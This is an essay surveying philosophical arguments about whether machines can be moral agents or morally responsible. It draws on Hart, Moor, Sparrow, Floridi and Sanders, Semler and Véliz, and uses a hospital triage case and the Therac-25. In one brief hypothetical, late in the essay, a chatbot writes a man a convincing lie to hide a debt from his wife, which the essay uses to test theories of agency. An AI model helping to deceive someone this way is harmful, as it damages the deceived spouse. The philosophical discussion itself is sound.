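# Can a machine be held morally responsible, and what follows for machine ethics

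## What responsibility means and how the argument runs

A person is morally responsible for something they did when praise or blame for it can be deserved or fitting. Most adults are responsible in this sense for much of what they do, but infants and thermostats are not. Machine ethics is the project of building machines that take moral considerations into account, and also the study of that project. The phrase goes back to a 1987 article by Mitchell Waldrop, and a research field formed around it in the 2000s. One philosophical argument, if sound, would rule out the most ambitious part of the project. The argument is that nothing is genuinely moral unless it can be responsible for what it does, and no machine can be responsible, so no machine can be moral.

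The answer depends a lot on what "responsible" means. The word has several uses that people easily confuse, and a single accident is enough to distinguish them.

### One patient and four questions

Suppose a hospital uses a program to set the order in which doctors see emergency department patients. The hospital bought the program from a company, which had trained it on past records. One night a woman who is having a heart attack comes in with nausea and an aching jaw, and the program ranks her low. By the time a doctor sees her, her heart has suffered lasting damage, and her family asks who is responsible.

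Responsibility can mean at least four things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them using a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

The family may want to know what caused the harm. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The low ranking meets this test, but so may the crowded waiting room, the small number of similar patients in the training records and the decision to buy the program. A cause in this sense need not be an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* (2001) gives the example of heavy spring rain, which is responsible for a rise in vegetation, though no one blames the rain.

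Or they may be asking whose job it was to prevent this. A job brings tasks and duties. The nurse was supposed to check the list, and the company's engineers were supposed to test the program on patients of many kinds. Porter and colleagues say that an AI system can have tasks but not duties. They also require that the person be able to carry out the role in practice. Hospitals could easily neglect this condition, for example by giving a nurse five seconds to check each ranking, which is too little time for the check to be a real safeguard.

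The law determines who must pay compensation. In common-law countries, a negligence claim succeeds if the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm of the kind the duty covered. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so the claim has to be against the hospital, the company or a member of staff. Porter and colleagues describe a worry that claims will too often fall on the clinician, who is nearest to the event and easiest to sue. People who study the problem call such a person a "liability sink". Legal liability is therefore a poor guide to who deserves to be held responsible.

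The remaining question is about blame, and with it moral responsibility proper, and its answer can differ from the answers to all the others. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but may well not be to blame if they had no reason to expect one. Porter and colleagues hold that causing a harm is necessary but never sufficient for being morally responsible for it.

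Real accidents are messier than the invented one. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for radiation treatment, massively overdosed six patients within two years and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists what lay behind it: software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and a poor response to the first accident reports. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she had learned to ignore them. The two researchers who analysed the case found it hard to place the blame on any single person, since each failing might have done no fatal harm without the rest. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Some fear something worse, a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which someone should answer although it would be unfair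 to hold anyone responsible. (Whether machines really produce such gaps is a contested matter.)

### What it takes to deserve blame

Aristotle observed in *Nicomachean Ethics* that people praise and blame what is voluntary, and pardon, or sometimes pity, what is not. He thought an act involuntary if it came about through compulsion or ignorance. Philosophers have drawn two conditions for blame from this. The control condition requires that the act originate in the agent, without compulsion from outside. The knowledge condition requires that the agent be aware of what they are doing. Porter and colleagues put these in practical terms, requiring that the person could in practice have chosen not to bring the harm about and could reasonably have foreseen it.

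By this test, it is unfair to blame the nurse if she could not have moved the patient up the list, or if she had no reason to suspect that the program did badly with patients like this one, whatever a court may decide. Forty people were waiting, and perhaps only a doctor was allowed to overrule the program. No one coerced the program, and it may have had more information about the patient than anyone in the building, but it is not at all clear that it chose anything or knew what a low ranking would mean for the patient. The control condition is disputed even for human beings. Some philosophers think that blame requires a real power to have done otherwise, while others, following Harry Frankfurt, think it is enough that a person acted for reasons of their own.

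Aristotle's account of responsibility is ambiguous in a way that matters especially for machines. Blame may be appropriate because the person deserves it, or because it is likely to improve them. The older Stanford entry calls these the merit-based and consequentialist views of responsibility, and scholars still disagree about which one Aristotle held. The argument against machine ethics relies on the merit-based view, in which being blameworthy means deserving blame. Engineers may do a great deal of good by retraining the ranking program after the accident so that its rankings improve, but this doesn't show that the program deserved blame.

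Two further terms distinguish ways of holding someone responsible. *Answerability* is being open to the demand to give one's own reasons for an action, and *accountability* is being open to sanction or correction for it. Usage varies. Porter and colleagues call a person accountable only if they deserve responses such as resentment and indignation, which makes desert part of the definition. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises, puts accountable and answerable together in its one question about moral responsibility. It is better to keep them apart, because a machine might satisfy one and fail the other. The program can plainly be corrected. It could also print out the factors that lowered the patient's score, but someone could still doubt that these were *its* reasons rather than a description of how it works.

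A *moral agent* is a being whose acts can be morally right or wrong, and a *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong. A being can be a patient without being an agent. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of simple animals that can feel pain but cannot make justified choices. Many writers define "moral agent" more narrowly. The older Stanford entry defines one as an agent to whom responsibility can be ascribed, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines moral agency as acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility for one's conduct. That survey uses a separate term, moral competence, for the ability to identify what is morally relevant in a situation and judge it suitably. On such definitions, a machine could be highly competent in moral matters without being a moral agent. But a definition cannot show that a moral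 agent must also be a responsible one, and whether it must is disputed.

### What machine ethics sets out to build

Müller describes machine ethics as ethics for machines as subjects, as opposed to the ethics of how people use machines as objects. Machine ethics covers a wide range of devices. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), by the philosopher James Moor, sets out the usual way of sorting them in the following scheme, where "robot" includes software.

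*Ethical impact agents* are things whose operation has good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's simplest example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. *Implicit ethical agents* have moral considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security, such as a cash machine that must pay out the right amount or a cockpit alarm that warns a pilot that the ground is close. *Explicit ethical agents* can identify ethical information in many situations, work out what to do and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Moor had to take his example of these from fiction, using Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. *Full ethical agents* do all this and also have consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

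The hospital's program is clearly an ethical impact agent. If its designers fixed a rule that chest pain never goes below a certain place in the queue, it is also an implicit ethical agent. To be an explicit one, it would have to do some of the moral reasoning itself. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) help to show when that happens by contrasting two systems. The first estimates a patient's blood sugar from video and offers insulin at a fixed threshold. Estimating the blood sugar is hard, but the ethical problem is trivial because the system only has to apply a single unambiguous rule. The second is a care robot that learns from examples when the duty to protect a patient's health should outweigh the duty to respect the patient's own choice, which is a difficult ethical problem. A system in charge of all the treatment decisions in a hospital would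 face many such problems, including which groups of patients should come first.

Moor's scheme is still in use; Czyszczoń (2025) asked whether its four levels remain useful for regulation under the European Union's AI Act. Moor thought sophisticated explicit agents were futuristic, but today a language model will give a moral judgment with supporting reasons on almost any case a user describes. It is unclear whether this makes the model an explicit ethical agent, because *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also notes that such models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and need not have a stable standpoint of their own.

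People have gone into this field for different reasons, and four aims turn up repeatedly:

- Machines that behave acceptably. Cave and colleagues call these "ethically aligned" and remark that any branch of engineering should want them.
- Machines that are moral agents in their own right. The phrase "artificial moral agent" often serves for this, but it has a weak sense as well as a strong one. In the weak sense it means a machine that makes moral decisions and acts on them, and questions of responsibility do not arise. In the strong sense the machine has responsibilities, and perhaps rights.
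- A better understanding of ethics. Moor thought that the attempt to program abstract moral ideas would refine them. One old difficulty is that a theory with several duties needs some principle for cases where the duties clash, and the hope that computers could help to find one was a major reason why the ethicist on the team writing in Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* took up the subject.
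- Relief for people from some moral decisions. Moor had in mind the aid effort after Hurricane Katrina, which he judged dangerously incompetent, and suggested that a machine might one day decide more competently and more fairly whom to help first. He did not think that competence settled the matter. There are decisions that people have good reason to keep for themselves, however well a machine would make them.

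Not everyone in the field accepts the second of these. Cave and colleagues deliberately leave agency out of their statement of the field's aims because the word raises the dispute over responsibility and rights. Moor thought that trying to build full ethical agents was "aiming too high, at least for now". Müller doubts that a consistent notion of machine ethics exists, because on the weaker versions a machine "has an ethics" only in a sense too thin for anyone to ordinarily accept, and the stronger versions may not yet apply to any machine.

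### The argument in steps

The case against machine ethics can now go into four lines.

1. Whatever is genuinely moral can be morally responsible.
2. No artificial system can be morally responsible.
3. So no artificial system is genuinely moral.
4. So machine ethics fails in its aim of building machines that are moral agents in their own right.

The argument is valid, meaning that if (1) and (2) are true, (3) must be true. A genuinely moral artificial system could be responsible, by (1), but no artificial system can be responsible, by (2), so no artificial system is genuinely moral. The same reasoning shows that trout are not mammals, because every mammal has lungs and no trout has lungs. The step to (4) also assumes that a moral agent in its own right would have to be genuinely moral, and few people on either side would object to that.

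The argument is valid only if its terms keep the same meanings throughout. Suppose a critic defends (1) by saying that a moral being must be able to give its own reasons, and defends (2) by saying that it is pointless to punish a computer. The first claim is about answerability and the second is about accountability, so no conclusion follows from them together. The critic also can't treat responsibility as just a matter of responding well to praise and correction, because a program that improves under training would then seem to have some claim to it, which would cast doubt on (2). Both premises must use "responsible" in the sense of deserving praise or blame.

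The argument also depends on the word "can". In premise (1) it refers to a capacity, so a moral being need not be to blame for anything in particular. In premise (2) it covers every artificial system that anyone could ever build, but people often support (2) with reasons about the systems of their own day. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that responsibility requires an agent that owns its commitments and whose states are about things in their own right, not because people give them meaning. On this account, language models only map inputs to outputs by learned probabilities, and the randomness in their answers does not amount to choice. Even if Keshet is right, this establishes (2) only for language models.

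Sentence (4) is also narrow in scope. A ranking program can put heart attacks at the top of the list whether or not anyone could blame it for failing to, so the argument does not directly affect the aim of acceptable behaviour. A philosopher can also still learn something by trying to write the program. The argument may, however, count against explicit ethical agents as well as full ones. Moor wanted explicit agents to act *from* ethical principles and not merely in accordance with them, and a critic may well argue that acting from principles requires a responsible agent.

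The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one of its premises. There are three ways to do this.

One can deny (1) and hold that a being may act rightly or wrongly, perhaps even for moral reasons, without being open to blame. The definitions that build responsibility into moral agency don't rule this out, because they make (1) true by choice of words, and a defender of machines can use another word for such a being. Premise (1) is also easily confused with its converse, that every morally responsible being is a moral agent. Porter and colleagues rely on the converse when they reason that AI systems cannot be morally responsible because they are not moral agents, since they cannot choose not to act as they do. One can accept either claim without the other.

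One can deny (2) and hold that some artificial system could meet the conditions for deserving blame. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) surveys the literature and finds a camp with a broadly similar view, which holds that a machine with sufficiently complex organisation could in principle have the rationality, interactivity and normative judgment that moral agency requires. The opposing camp replies that present systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or intentionality, or that they act in accordance with reasons without acting for them.

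Another response is to change which agent is being judged, since it may have been a mistake to ask about the program by itself. The hospital is an organised body with staff, procedures and software. It makes decisions, and people naturally blame it. Porter and colleagues follow the prevailing view that institutions can be morally responsible, although in their account this responsibility ultimately comes down to that of the human members. They also mention teams of humans and AI systems as a kind of actor that their scheme might later have to include. This response contradicts neither premise, because one can accept that the program alone is not a moral agent and still look for one in something larger that the program belongs to or resembles. But a morally responsible hospital may not be what someone who set out to build a moral machine wanted.

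## Must a moral agent be a responsible one?

Many philosophers think premise (1), that whatever is genuinely moral can be morally responsible, hardly needs an argument. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* derives it in two steps. To have moral duties is to be subject to moral standards, and anything subject to moral standards is responsible under them for what it does. The article treats both steps as comparatively uncontroversial conceptual claims. Brey (2014) finds that most definitions describe a moral agent as able to reason and act with reference to right and wrong, expected by others to keep to moral standards, and responsible for what it does.

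In a normal adult these features come together, but this doesn't show that responsibility follows from the others. A teacher can judge that a seven-year-old's behaviour falls short of a standard of honesty without thinking that the child deserves blame as an adult would. Anyone defending premise (1) has to explain why responsibility belongs with the other features.

### Agents that people can hold responsible

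Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, starts from what computer scientists usually mean by an agent. Dai calls this "mechanistic" agency and takes the definition from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. An agent has states that represent how things are and states that specify how it requires things to be, and it can process both to intervene when they don't match. A language model plausibly qualifies, because its weights and activations represent things, its prompt and fine-tuning give it a goal, and it intervenes by producing text.

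Dai then holds that such an agent is a *moral* agent if and only if people can hold it responsible. List and Pettit give three conditions for this. The agent must face a choice between right and wrong, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. Dai allows that a language model might meet the first two but doubts the third, because writing that an action is better is not the same as taking it. A model does control its own text, but on that basis it could be held responsible only for single passages, not for patterns of harm that build up over many of them. Dai adds that there may be no way to enforce a judgment against a model. Engineers can "improve" it, but that only raises again the question of how it ought to behave.

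This is a thin defence of premise (1). List and Pettit's conditions pick out the agents that can be held responsible, but Dai assumes without argument that only these are moral agents. The doubt about control also depends on what the machine is connected to. In one of Dai's own examples, a model directs a robot arm to carry a bowl to the sink, and the model certainly has some control over the bowl. Enforcement bears on accountability but not on desert, since a murderer who dies before trial deserved blame despite escaping every sanction.

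Dai prefers another view of agency, the "volitional" view, drawn from the philosopher Charles Taylor. On this view, an agent weighs its motives by asking what kind of being it would become by acting on them, as someone might refuse to do a cowardly thing because they want to be brave. An agent also has purposes of its own, which Taylor illustrates with a computer that calculates a payroll. If someone runs the same program tomorrow to get the digits of pi, the machine is then calculating pi, because its purpose comes from its user. An AI system would therefore not be an agent at all, and so not a moral one. But a critic who argues this way, from the fact that the system lacks purposes of its own, doesn't need premise (1).

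### Decisions that belong to someone

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, gives a better reason for the link, building on the work of the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Sparrow imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live for another ten years in reduced health. Adam can't decide, so he installs an app that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of ethicists would give. He does what it suggests and sleeps well.

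Sparrow thinks this is a caricature of moral reasoning. Yet there is nothing wrong with Brian using an app to calculate the compound interest on a mortgage, or with Charles taking a noisy car to a garage and following the mechanic's advice. If the advice turns out to be bad, Brian and Charles can console themselves that they relied on a good source, but Adam can't, and any remorse he feels will be about his own decision.

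Sparrow, following Gaita, argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person. Anyone competent could do Brian's sum and get the same answer, but no one else can make Adam's decision for him, however much advice he gets. This doesn't make ethics a matter of opinion, because Adam can't make his choice right by approving of it. The weight of moral advice also depends on who gives it. A sentence that is profound from someone who has lived through a similar choice may be banal printed on a tea towel. In Gaita's phrase, the adviser "stands behind" the words, and Sparrow argues that a machine cannot do this because it has no life that could show it understood what was at stake.

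The same holds when the machine acts. Sparrow says its decisions are not decisions *for it*, because no one can make sense of its feeling remorse or of guilt blighting its life. In a footnote, he describes this as another way of saying that machines cannot be held responsible. So premise (1) is more than a definition for him, because being moral and being responsible both require someone whose decision it is.

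Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, agrees that ethics is personal but changes the story so that Adam has lived for a long time with an AI called Hal, which has recorded and analysed enough of his behaviour to predict most of his choices. Adam is desperate and short of time. He considers flipping a coin, which seems flippant, and then asks himself who knew his father best. He did, and Hal knows Adam best. Gogoshin suggests that we no longer feel like criticising Adam when he consults Hal. Gogoshin also argues that someone may read a line on a tea towel, know nothing about who put it there, and rightly take it to heart.

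Hal seems a better adviser than the app, but the new story supports most of Sparrow's position. Adam still makes the decision, as Gogoshin says. Hal only tells him which choice fits his own values, and it can do that without having any values itself.

Gogoshin has two other challenges that bear more directly on premise (1). First, in most moral failures, people know what they should do but don't do it because they are weak, selfish or not paying attention, and a machine might be better than they are at doing what it knows it should. If Hal could do that, Gogoshin sees no reason to rule it out as a future moral agent. Second, imagining guilt holds people back from acting badly, and feeling it reforms them afterwards, but this may only be how *human* morality works. Some other being might notice what matters morally, and be moved by it, without being able to feel remorse.

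Sparrow has to deny this, and the story of Adam doesn't help him do so, since Adam is a man who feels remorse like anyone else. But Gogoshin offers only a possibility. To show that premise (1) is false, she would need an actual example of a being that is moral in some real sense but not responsible.

### Words that no one stands behind

Such an example might come from judgment instead of action, if a machine could judge that cruelty is wrong without being responsible for anything. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) gives a reason to think that it can't.

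They rely on the pragmatist philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to make a commitment. A speaker who says that a thing is made of copper is committed to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium, and is responsible for giving reasons if someone objects. The commitment extends to action. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and confidently announces that the house is on fire, but isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run. The child has said the words without grasping what they mean. He also imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as they could from a photocell's signal, but the parrot hasn't claimed anything.

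Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't assert anything, because asserting is an act for which the speaker is responsible and machines can't be responsible for their acts. On their view, a machine's outputs give no one a reason to believe anything until a person vouches for them. People seldom notice this "testimony gap" because someone, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, has usually vouched already. The gap is easier to see in war, where having soldiers routinely attack whatever targets a machine lists is hardly better than letting the machine fire. A community can settle who is qualified to vouch for a machine, and for what, but it may always find later that its trust was misplaced, so Sparrow and Flenady think the gap can only be "plastered over".

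The hospital program from the earlier example has the same problem. A nurse who took the woman's low ranking as a reason to let her wait was relying on someone's word that the program works. The company may have vouched for the program's average performance, but that doesn't mean anyone there claimed that this particular patient could wait, and it might be unjust to treat them as if they had.

*Asymmetric Communication* similarly argues that people assess what a machine produces, but that the machine does not keep track of who is committed to what, a practice Brandom calls "scorekeeping".

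If this is right, a machine's moral verdicts are not judgments, and premise (1) is harder to reject. But Brandom's notion of responsibility is answerability, whereas the argument against machine ethics is about deserving blame. A speaker can make assertions without being fully blameworthy. A ten-year-old can say that the house is on fire, mean it, explain how she knows and run outside, though few people would consider her as blameworthy as an adult. Sparrow and Flenady's own reasons for denying that machines are responsible concern remorse, punishment and desert, and these reasons don't show that a machine could never answer for a claim. They do note that a chatbot can report that red things are coloured but can't stop when a light turns red, though that limit doesn't apply to a driverless car.

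### Morality without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders deliberately separate morality from responsibility. They want a concept of moral agent that does not require free will, mental states or responsibility, and they call the result "mind-less morality".

Their main tool is the *level of abstraction*, which is the set of features that an observer chooses to track. Someone thinking of buying a used car may track its locks and previous owners, while a mechanic tracks the engine and the paintwork. Neither is mistaken, but they end up with different models of the same car. Floridi and Sanders think that whether something is an agent can only be settled at a stated level. At that level it must have three properties:

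- *Interactivity*: the thing and its surroundings can act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its own state without this being a direct response to something outside.
- *Adaptability*: its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

Their best example is Menace, a device made of matchboxes that plays noughts and crosses, which Donald Michie described in 1961. There are about 300 boxes, one for each position in which Menace might have to move, and each contains beads whose colours stand for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator takes a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead for each move it made. If the game is a draw, the operator replaces each of these beads with two of the same colour, and if Menace wins, with four. Bad moves gradually disappear from the boxes, and after enough games Menace never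 loses.

Suppose someone watches a single game and can't see the boxes. Menace responds to its opponent and its choices are unpredictable, so at this level it is interactive and autonomous, but there is no sign of learning. Over a whole tournament the observer sees it improve, so it is also adaptable and therefore an agent. But an observer who looks inside the boxes sees that the improvement is a count of beads changing under a fixed rule. At this level Menace isn't adaptable, so it isn't an agent. Floridi and Sanders deny that this makes agency a matter of taste, because some levels suit a given purpose better than others. Users of commercial software, for instance, normally can't see the code.

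Floridi and Sanders call an action morally significant if it can cause moral good or evil, and they count any agent capable of such actions as a moral agent. They imagine two hospital carers, one a human and the other a machine. Both respond to the patient, make flexible decisions and revise their methods, but one kills the patient and the other cures her. An observer who looks only at this behaviour can't tell which carer is the machine. Floridi and Sanders also define goodness by a threshold. A mail filter, for example, is good if the share of messages it misdirects stays within a limit, and it is up to people to set that limit.

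Floridi and Sanders accept that it would be ridiculous to blame a machine. They call it "accountable" only in the sense that it is the source of good or evil, not that it is open to sanction. They think the objection from responsibility wrongly reduces all moral assessment to deciding who deserves praise or blame. Parents assess what small children do long before the children are responsible for it. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a lost walker is the source of something good, even though the dog treats the search as a game. Oedipus was the source of evil when he killed his father and married his mother, but he was not to blame, because he had tried hard to avoid both. They suggest that the equivalent of censure for a machine is to modify it, disconnect it from the network or delete it.

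An obvious objection is that "moral agent" is here only a new name for dangerous equipment. A boiler controller might learn from the tenants' habits and one night send scalding water to a shower. At a suitable level the controller meets all three criteria, and it has caused harm, so on this account it is a moral agent that has done evil. A safety inspector would call it defective and take it out of service, and the inspector doesn't seem to have missed anything.

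Floridi and Sanders might answer that a word for such a source is useful in cases like the Therac-25, where it is hard to blame any one person for the harm. But an inspector can identify the faulty controller without calling it a moral agent, and calling it one risks drawing attention away from its makers. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how computers differ from human moral agents, and asks whether a self-modifying program could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible.

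Critics have also challenged the three criteria, for example in *Levels of abstraction and morality*. Menace suggests one difficulty, since opening a box can turn it from an agent into a non-agent. This seems harmless when we are deciding how best to model a game, but it is much odder to think that whether someone did wrong could depend on how closely an observer looked. A defender of premise (1) can let Floridi and Sanders use "moral agent" as they like, since no one denied that machines cause good and harm and that people should fix the harmful ones. But their example of the small child is a good one, and it points to something more than causing harm.

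### Acts that are wrong and agents who are not to blame

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, develops that thought by distinguishing two types of moral agent. A *deontic* moral agent can perform morally wrong acts ("deontic" means concerning duty and permission). A *responsible* moral agent can also be blameworthy for its wrong acts, which Semler calls being "accountable". Every responsible moral agent is deontic, but some deontic moral agents may not be responsible.

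Semler argues that a deontic moral agent must do more than cause harm. Its acts must come from its beliefs, desires and intentions. In Semler's example, a piece of ice on the pavement makes a pedestrian fall, which is bad, but no one expects ice to meet moral standards. Floridi and Sanders would agree that ice is not an agent, but their reason is that it doesn't adapt. Semler's agent must also have moral concepts, because it would be unfair to hold it to standards it can't understand. A lion that kills a gazelle acts, but it does no wrong because it lacks these concepts.

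Responsible moral agency requires two more things. One is the capacity to recognise moral reasons *as* moral reasons and to act differently because of them. The other is moral understanding, which means grasping why an act matters and how different moral reasons bear on each other. Semler presents all four conditions as necessary but doesn't claim they are sufficient. Many philosophers would dispute leaving consciousness off the list.

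Semler does not count a toddler as a moral agent of either type if he shares his toys only so that other children will play with him. The toddler would refuse to share if that got him more playtime. He acts for a reason and follows a moral rule, but his reason isn't a moral one and he has no moral concepts yet. Suzie, an older child, punches a classmate. Most people would say this was wrong, and Semler argues that they mean it literally and not just as a way to educate her, because they would say the same of a child they had only heard about and would never meet.

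The psychopath is a harder case. On one plausible description, he knows which acts are wrong but doesn't treat their wrongness as a reason not to do them. If so, he acts wrongly when he hurts someone but is not fully responsible, which makes him only a deontic moral agent. Semler points out that the evidence about real psychopaths is mixed, and that any who meet the conditions for responsibility are responsible.

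Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to hide a debt from his wife, and it writes him a convincing lie. Floridi and Sanders could count the chatbot as a source of harm if it meets their criteria at the chosen level of observation. It looks adaptable to the man, because its replies change as he corrects it, but an engineer knows, as Dai notes, that running the model doesn't change its weights. Semler's account doesn't depend on the level of observation. It requires a moral agent to have concepts, and one test is whether it can recombine them. A being that can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A chatbot can produce recombined sentences about lies and promises, but it must also be able to act. Semler argues that existing AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions and very little moral competence, which would make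 the chatbot neither type of agent. Someone who thinks it does have beliefs and goals could apply the same test and conclude that it did something wrong.

One could object that Suzie is just less responsible, not a separate type of agent. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees, but being able to act wrongly does not. Adults can also act wrongly without being responsible. If someone forces Kanav to steal a colleague's dog, the theft is still wrong, although he isn't to blame. And if one act can be wrong in this way, there could be an agent whose wrong acts are *all* like that.

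This last inference is the weakest part of the case. Kanav has an excuse here but is generally a responsible person, and a defender of premise (1) can say that his act counts as wrong only because he is generally responsible. Semler finds it implausible that a simple capacity should depend on a more sophisticated one, but this sometimes happens. Breaking a promise takes no great skill, for example, but only someone who is able to make promises can do it.

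The distinction therefore depends mainly on the example of children. The defender of premise (1) can reply either that Suzie did nothing wrong or that she is responsible, if only slightly. It is hard to believe that she did nothing wrong. Holding her slightly responsible is more reasonable, but it makes premise (1) much less demanding, since the premise then requires no more responsibility than a child has. Where full responsibility begins is also open to argument. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that it is wrong to do so. Many readers of the novel will think Huck deserves praise, and the philosopher Nomy Arpaly holds that he responds to the moral reasons in front of him. Semler argues that Huck doesn't yet understand those reasons well enough to deserve praise.

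### What is left of the premise

If the distinction holds, "genuinely moral" in premise (1) can mean two things. If it means being able to act rightly or wrongly, premise (1) is false, because Suzie can act wrongly without being a responsible moral agent, and a machine might one day be in the same position. If it means being a responsible moral agent, premise (1) is true but trivial, and the conclusion that no machine is genuinely moral only repeats premise (2). Semler accordingly holds that arguments from lack of responsibility count only against artificial *responsible* agents. Such arguments are still a problem for anyone who hopes to build one of Moor's full ethical agents.

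The critic could drop the argument about responsibility and rely on Semler's weaker conditions instead. Under these conditions, nothing can act wrongly without intentions and moral concepts, so if machines can't have these, they can't be even the lesser type of moral agent. Semler thinks that Moor's other three kinds of ethical agent, as Moor defines them, don't meet these conditions, however well they behave. This needn't trouble engineers who only want a machine to behave *as if* it were a moral agent, but Semler asks them to say so clearly, since the name "artificial moral agent" suggests that the machine really is one.

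A machine that could do wrong but could not deserve blame would create a responsibility gap, a wrong for which no one is to blame. Semler illustrates this with two bad appointments. If a bank manager puts a giraffe in charge of security and it carries off the money, only the manager has done wrong, because giraffes can't steal. If an official puts a child in charge of welfare payments and the child shares them out unfairly, both have done wrong, but no one is to blame for the child's part. As long as the hospital's program is like the giraffe, the woman's family can ask who bought it, who tested it and who relied on it, and there is no further wrong to answer for. If its makers turned it into a deontic moral agent and nothing more, the program could also do wrong, and no one would be to blame for its part. So someone who rejects premise (1) still has a reason to care whether a machine could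 be responsible.

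## Arguments that machines lack what responsibility needs

Critics usually defend premise (2), that no artificial system can be morally responsible, by arguing that nothing can deserve praise or blame without a certain capacity, and that machines lack it. Candidates include consciousness, intention, free will and the capacity to suffer punishment.

Engineers usually reply that they can build X if the critic says exactly what it is. Premise (2) covers every artificial system that anyone could ever make, so the argument fails if a machine with X is possible, even if no one has built one yet. Such a machine might still lack something else that responsibility needs, but the critic would have to identify what that is.

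The reply works best when X is something a system does, such as changing its plans when it learns a new fact. It works badly when X is a feeling, because even if an engineer built a machine that had the feeling, a doubter could still say that the machine would behave the same way without it. The reply fails if X is something no engineer could give a machine, such as a freedom that no mechanism could produce or the lack of a designer.

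### Whether blame requires feeling

The *standard view* is that moral agency requires inner states such as consciousness, while the *functionalist view* is that the right behaviour or organisation is enough. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, defends the standard view with a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind. A philosophical zombie is an exact physical copy of a human being that behaves as people do but has no experiences, so it cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz imagines *moral* zombies, which give to charity and betray their friends but never feel empathy, guilt or pain. They could do a great deal of good and harm, as hurricanes can, and she asks whether they would be moral agents. She thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies, because algorithms already affect who gets a job or goes to jail, and there is no good evidence that they feel anything.

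Véliz's best argument is about a woman who asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie stops, but it has never felt pain, and Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping has no idea what aching arms feel like and is only following an instruction. Its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number for how much each one counts.

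These examples rest on a general claim about *reasons-responsiveness*, the capacity to recognise reasons and to change what one does because of them. Véliz holds that no one deserves praise or blame without this capacity. Responding to moral reasons, on this view, takes some understanding of what it is to hurt or help someone, which only a being that has felt pain and pleasure can have. It needn't have felt the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour, but a being that has never felt anything has no experience to draw on. Véliz concludes that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are the same, because nothing could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without feeling.

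Véliz adds that a machine without feelings can only follow stand-ins for moral reasons. A programmer might tell it never to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception, but sooner or later a case will come up that no one thought of. This point is weaker now, because it fits programs that follow written rules, and a language model has no trouble with the vaccination case. Véliz also wrote that no one can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, but people now change language models' answers that way every day. These developments don't weaken the argument about the foot, because it applies even to a moral zombie, which behaves exactly as a person would.

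Semler disagrees with Véliz, accepting that a moral agent needs access consciousness but denying that it needs phenomenal consciousness. A mental state is *access conscious* if its content is available for reasoning and memory, and *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it.

Semler goes through the four conditions for responsible moral agency and looks for one that requires feeling. Action requires beliefs, but Kaitlyn can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport for Zurich because of it, even if there is nothing it is like for her to believe this. Moral concepts don't seem to require feeling either, since someone who has never lost anyone can have the concept of grief. Responding to moral reasons is a harder case. Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or take a slow one and injure no one. He has to notice the bystander, count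 the injury as a reason against the quick path, and choose the slow one for that reason. Semler argues that Aleks could do all this without feeling anything.

The last condition is moral understanding. Semler notes that teachers find out whether a student understands a topic by asking questions and seeing whether she can apply it to new cases. They don't need to know what understanding feels like to her, and the feeling is a poor guide because people often feel they understand something when they are wrong.

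Véliz says that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can "feel the pull of reason". Semler replies that this describes how people often make decisions, not how every possible agent has to. If we learned that a woman had made thoughtful moral decisions without any feelings influencing them, we wouldn't conclude that she had failed to respond to reasons. Semler also points out that a man doesn't know first-hand what it is like to be a woman in his workplace. If that prevented him from understanding why it matters how he treats his colleagues, he would have an excuse for treating them badly.

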